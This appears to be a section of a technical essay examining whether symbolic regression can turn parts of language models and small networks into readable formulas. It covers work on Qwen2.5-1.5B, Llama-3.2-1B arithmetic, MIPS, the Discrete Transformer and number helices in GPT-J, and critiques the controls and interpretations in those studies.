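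Even one simple concept can be spread over the whole vector. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, represents a whole number approximately as a combination of nine simple functions, spread over 4,096 entries. A search on one entry would have to separate these functions from everything else the model stores there.

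Sparse autoencoders are a possible remedy. These networks rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a long list, and symbolic regression could use the strengths of those features as its variables. However, GPT-J represents a number using several directions, so a list with one direction per feature may still split the number across several features.

### Tokens and stored facts

A force changes smoothly with distance, so a formula that fits the force at some distances usually fits it at those in between. Tokens have no such order, because the numbers that identify them are arbitrary. Two tokens with neighbouring numbers may have unrelated meanings. Even positions in space lost their natural order when the transformer trained on orbits received them as tokens.

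Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Opening the AI black box* that look-up tables can completely describe each layer of a network whose inputs are discrete. A table has a short formula if its entries follow a rule, as in a multiplication table, but a table of facts generally has no such formula. Suppose a model has memorised the birthplaces of 1,000 people, each in one of 1,000 towns. If there is no pattern, each fact takes about 10 bits, so the table takes about 10,000. A formula of 25 symbols, each chosen from 32 possibilities, holds 125 bits, and a dozen 32-bit constants would add fewer than 400. Most such tables therefore have no formula nearly that short, however good the search.

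A language model needs many facts of this kind to predict text. Distilling the parts that store these facts into short formulas would discard most of the facts.

### Work spread over many components

A graph network sums messages of limited width, which pushes the edge model towards computing a force. A language model's architecture doesn't give any component a particular quantity to compute. Each MLP adds its output to the same residual stream, so training can divide one calculation among several layers or use one layer for many calculations.

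van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, measured how widely a transformer spreads one small task. Their transformer isn't a language model, but it has the same kinds of component. It reads a table of data and writes a formula symbol by symbol. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads and MLPs, within the part that reads the data, that could still make the network write "sin" where it should. Depending on the method, the set had between 52 and 69 components. The method they found most reliable gave 57.

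Addition in GPT-J is similarly spread out. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the most important 1 per cent of its neurons, the individual units inside its MLPs, and replaced the others with their averages. The model still completed 80 per cent of the additions, but with 4,587 neurons remaining. A perfect formula for one MLP would describe only part of the calculation, along with whatever unrelated work that MLP does.

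### Replacing layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B

Tan and colleagues nevertheless replaced whole MLPs in Qwen2.5-1.5B with formulas, mainly to make the model faster. They used principal component analysis to compress each MLP's inputs to 32 weighted sums and its outputs to eight. PySR then searched for eight formulas in 32 variables, using 6,000 samples of text from Wikipedia. In the modified model, the formulas compute the eight outputs and a linear step expands them back to 1,536. The compression and expansion steps together have about 61,000 weights, compared with 41.3 million in the original MLP.

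They measured the damage by perplexity,

exp(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The original model's perplexity was 10.79, which means that it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

Replacing a single layer usually raised perplexity by between 0.44 and 1.26. The exceptions, counting from 0, were layer 0 (an increase of 107), layer 1 (1,982) and layer 27 (6.3). Compression caused most of the increase in layers 0 and 27. In layer 1, compression alone raised perplexity by only 4.8, so the formulas must be responsible for the rest. One possible explanation is that a term such as 1/x becomes enormous for a few tokens.

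Tan and colleagues then replaced layers together, starting with the least harmful to replace (15, 17, 10 and 13). They compared the formulas with two controls. One ran the original MLPs on compressed inputs and compressed their outputs, and the other skipped the MLPs.

| Layers replaced | Added perplexity: formulas | Compression only | Skipping | Throughput gain: formulas | Skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
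| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.973 | 1.004 | 1.289 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 3.415 | 4.274 | 4.555 | 12.6% | 13.2% |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% | 30.5% |

The formulas and compression alone do almost equal damage up to three layers. The amounts diverge from four layers, and at ten the formulas do a third as much damage as compression. Tan and colleagues nonetheless describe the two amounts as nearly identical in most cases, and conclude that compression causes most of the damage.

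This advantage is weak evidence that the formulas match the MLPs closely. From seven layers on, running the MLPs on compressed inputs is worse than skipping them. Each MLP receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, and its errors then distort the inputs of the next. The short formulas probably respond less sharply to such inputs. An earlier test on layers 7, 14 and 21 fits this explanation. With the number of input components fixed, passing on more of the MLPs' output at first reduced the damage but then increased it.

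Skipping the MLP is the more useful comparison, and the formulas do better throughout. But Tan and colleagues skipped an MLP by replacing it with a function that returns its input unchanged. Taken literally, this adds a copy of the input to the residual stream, whereas a skipped layer should add nothing. A fairer control would return the MLP's average output. The formulas already include this average, because principal component analysis subtracts it before the search and adds it back afterwards.

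Another useful control would be a linear map from the same 32 variables to the same eight outputs. It would have only 264 constants and take seconds to fit. The experiment includes neither control, so the formulas' advantage might come mostly from the average output and a few linear terms.

The gain in speed is modest too. Replacing four layers raises throughput by 9.8 per cent but perplexity by 24 per cent. With five layers replaced, the model has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B (14.21), but Llama is 14 per cent faster. This comparison is approximate because the two models divide text into different tokens. Tan and colleagues also warn that the formulas, which were fitted and tested on the same kind of text, may do worse on other kinds.

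Readers could not learn much from these formulas even if Tan and colleagues had printed them, because each variable is a weighted sum of 1,536 entries that have no individual meaning. Even a formula as short as 0.3z₄z₇ would be uninformative unless someone worked out what z₄ and z₇ represent. The experiment therefore tests formulas as a way to compress a model, but does not explain what an MLP computes.

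### Arithmetic with Llama-3.2-1B

Treating the whole model as one function avoids the problem of meaningless variables. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B to add and multiply three-digit numbers, count the 1s in a string of six binary digits, and convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. A program extracted the final number from each reply, and PySR searched for a formula that gave the same answers. The correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but selecting by score never picked it.

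For multiplication, the selected formula was

x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)).

This is the correct product plus an extra term. Tan and colleagues interpret such terms as systematic errors by the model, but this one behaves more like a fit to a few wrong answers. For 896 of the 900 three-digit values of x₀, the term changes the answer by less than 4x₁. At the other four values (132, 223, 842 and 933), its denominator is close to zero, and it changes the answer by about 90x₁ or more. The data probably contained one or more wildly wrong answers there, and the search found a term that spikes to fit them, since the model is unlikely to have a special rule for those four numbers. The program that extracted the numbers could even have produced the wrong answers.

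Real systematic errors would probably depend on digits, for example when the model fails to carry a 1. The last digit repeats every 10 numbers, but sin x₀ repeats every 6.28. Tan and colleagues allowed sine to take only a single variable or constant as input, so the search couldn't adjust this period and had no simple way to describe digit-dependent errors.

The printed temperature formula gives about 32 °F for 30 °C, where the correct answer is 86 °F. It probably contains a misprint, because a formula that is longer and less accurate than the correct one, 1.8x + 32, could not have stayed on the front.

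For counting, the selected formula uses only the first four of the six digits. Tan and colleagues suggest a possible link to theoretical results showing that transformers can't, in general, count exactly in strings of arbitrary length. But these strings all have six digits, so that limit doesn't explain the failure. There are only 64 possible strings, so one could test the model on all of them and list its answers instead of fitting a formula.

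A direct test would compare the selected formula with the correct one on prompts the search hadn't used. If the extra terms predict the model's mistakes on those prompts, they describe the model; otherwise, they only fit scattered errors.

### Programs from small recurrent networks

Discrete inputs are less of an obstacle when the network is small and the task follows a rule. Michaud and colleagues built a program called MIPS that turns such networks into Python code. It uses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden vector after each step:

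1. MIPS looks for the smallest network that performs the task with perfect accuracy.
2. It simplifies the weights with transformations that leave the network's behaviour unchanged, and rounds weights that are almost whole numbers.
3. It records the hidden vectors, which often form tight clusters, and assigns whole numbers or bits to the clusters. For example, hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
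4. The network's two functions are now look-up tables of whole numbers or bits, and MIPS searches for a short formula for each.

The network that added two binary numbers had four clusters, which represented two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS found that the new digit is 1 when an odd number of three bits (the old carry and the next two input digits) are 1, and that the new carry is 1 when at least two of them are. This is the method taught in school. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the resulting program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers longer than those in the tests. Because every step is discrete, the program can also match the network exactly, unlike a formula for a force law.

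MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already removed tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the 30 failures occurred during extraction. Sometimes noise put a few wrong numbers in the look-up table, and no short formula fitted it. Other networks, such as those that had to find the most frequent number in a list, used continuous values, and their hidden vectors didn't form the clusters that MIPS needs.

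### Transformers built for extraction

Zhang and colleagues changed the transformer architecture to remove superposition. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each component appends its result to the list. Attention heads can only copy a value from one position to another, and each small MLP reads only two numbers from the list. Training gradually forces every component to use a definite set of inputs.

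PySR then searches for a two-variable formula for each small MLP. Zhang and colleagues didn't use symbolic regression on the attention heads. They tested whether each head always copied from a fixed distance back, or always copied the largest or smallest recent value. Heads that fitted neither pattern had a negligible effect on the answer.

One task was to decide whether exactly one of two neighbouring bits, a and b, is 1. The search gave this formula for the MLP:

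m = 3.57(a − 0.41)(b − 0.41) − 0.61.

The output layer combined m with the two bits as −0.56m + 0.17a + 0.17b. Multiplied out, this is about 0.99a + 0.99b − 2.00ab + 0.01, very close to the exact rule a + b − 2ab. Even in this network, the MLP doesn't compute the rule alone, so a researcher who read only the formula for m would see unexplained constants and would have to combine all the parts to find the rule.

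The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. The Discrete Transformer also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle. Its worst result was 0.02, for motion in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules PySR's basic operators can't express.

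An extracted program describes one way to do a task, and that way depends on the network's design. Networks that had to find the larger of two numbers normally computed it with an MLP, but when Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to copy the larger number instead. The method also can't convert an existing language model, because it needs a model built for it from the start, and Zhang and colleagues tested only small ones.

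### Numbers on a helix

Researchers have found formula-like structure in ordinary transformers, but mostly by proposing a formula themselves. The best-known case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. As Kantamneni and Tegmark recount, a group led by Neel Nanda found in 2023 that a small transformer had learned to represent each number as an angle and add the angles. Other researchers later named this method the Clock algorithm. Its underlying formula is

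cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports that some transformers learn to do modular addition with a method called Clock, while others learn a different method called Pizza. A formula derived from one trained network therefore may not describe another network trained on the same task.

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in three language models that add numbers from 0 to 99. They first examined how GPT-J's internal vector changes from one number to the next, and found a steady trend together with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. This gave the form

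vector for a = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a table of constants that they fitted by ordinary regression. With one period, this curve is a helix, which circles round as it moves forward.

One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix replaced the vector for the first number in an addition problem with the fitted vector for a different number. This raised the model's score for the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for that number's real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. The helix therefore describes what the model needs for addition well. For multiplying by 1.5, nine principal components did better than the helix (6.65 against 5.16), so the model must also represent numbers in ways that the helix misses.

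They also fitted formulas to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons. Each formula is a sum of linear terms and cosines in a, b and a + b, with 27 constants. When the formulas replaced the neurons' real inputs, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it achieved with those inputs. This is much closer to distillation, but the formulas use about 124,000 constants in total to describe part of a calculation whose correct formula is a + b.

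Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect that the model uses the cosine formula above for this step. If so, they proposed the most important formula in the calculation but did not extract it from the model.
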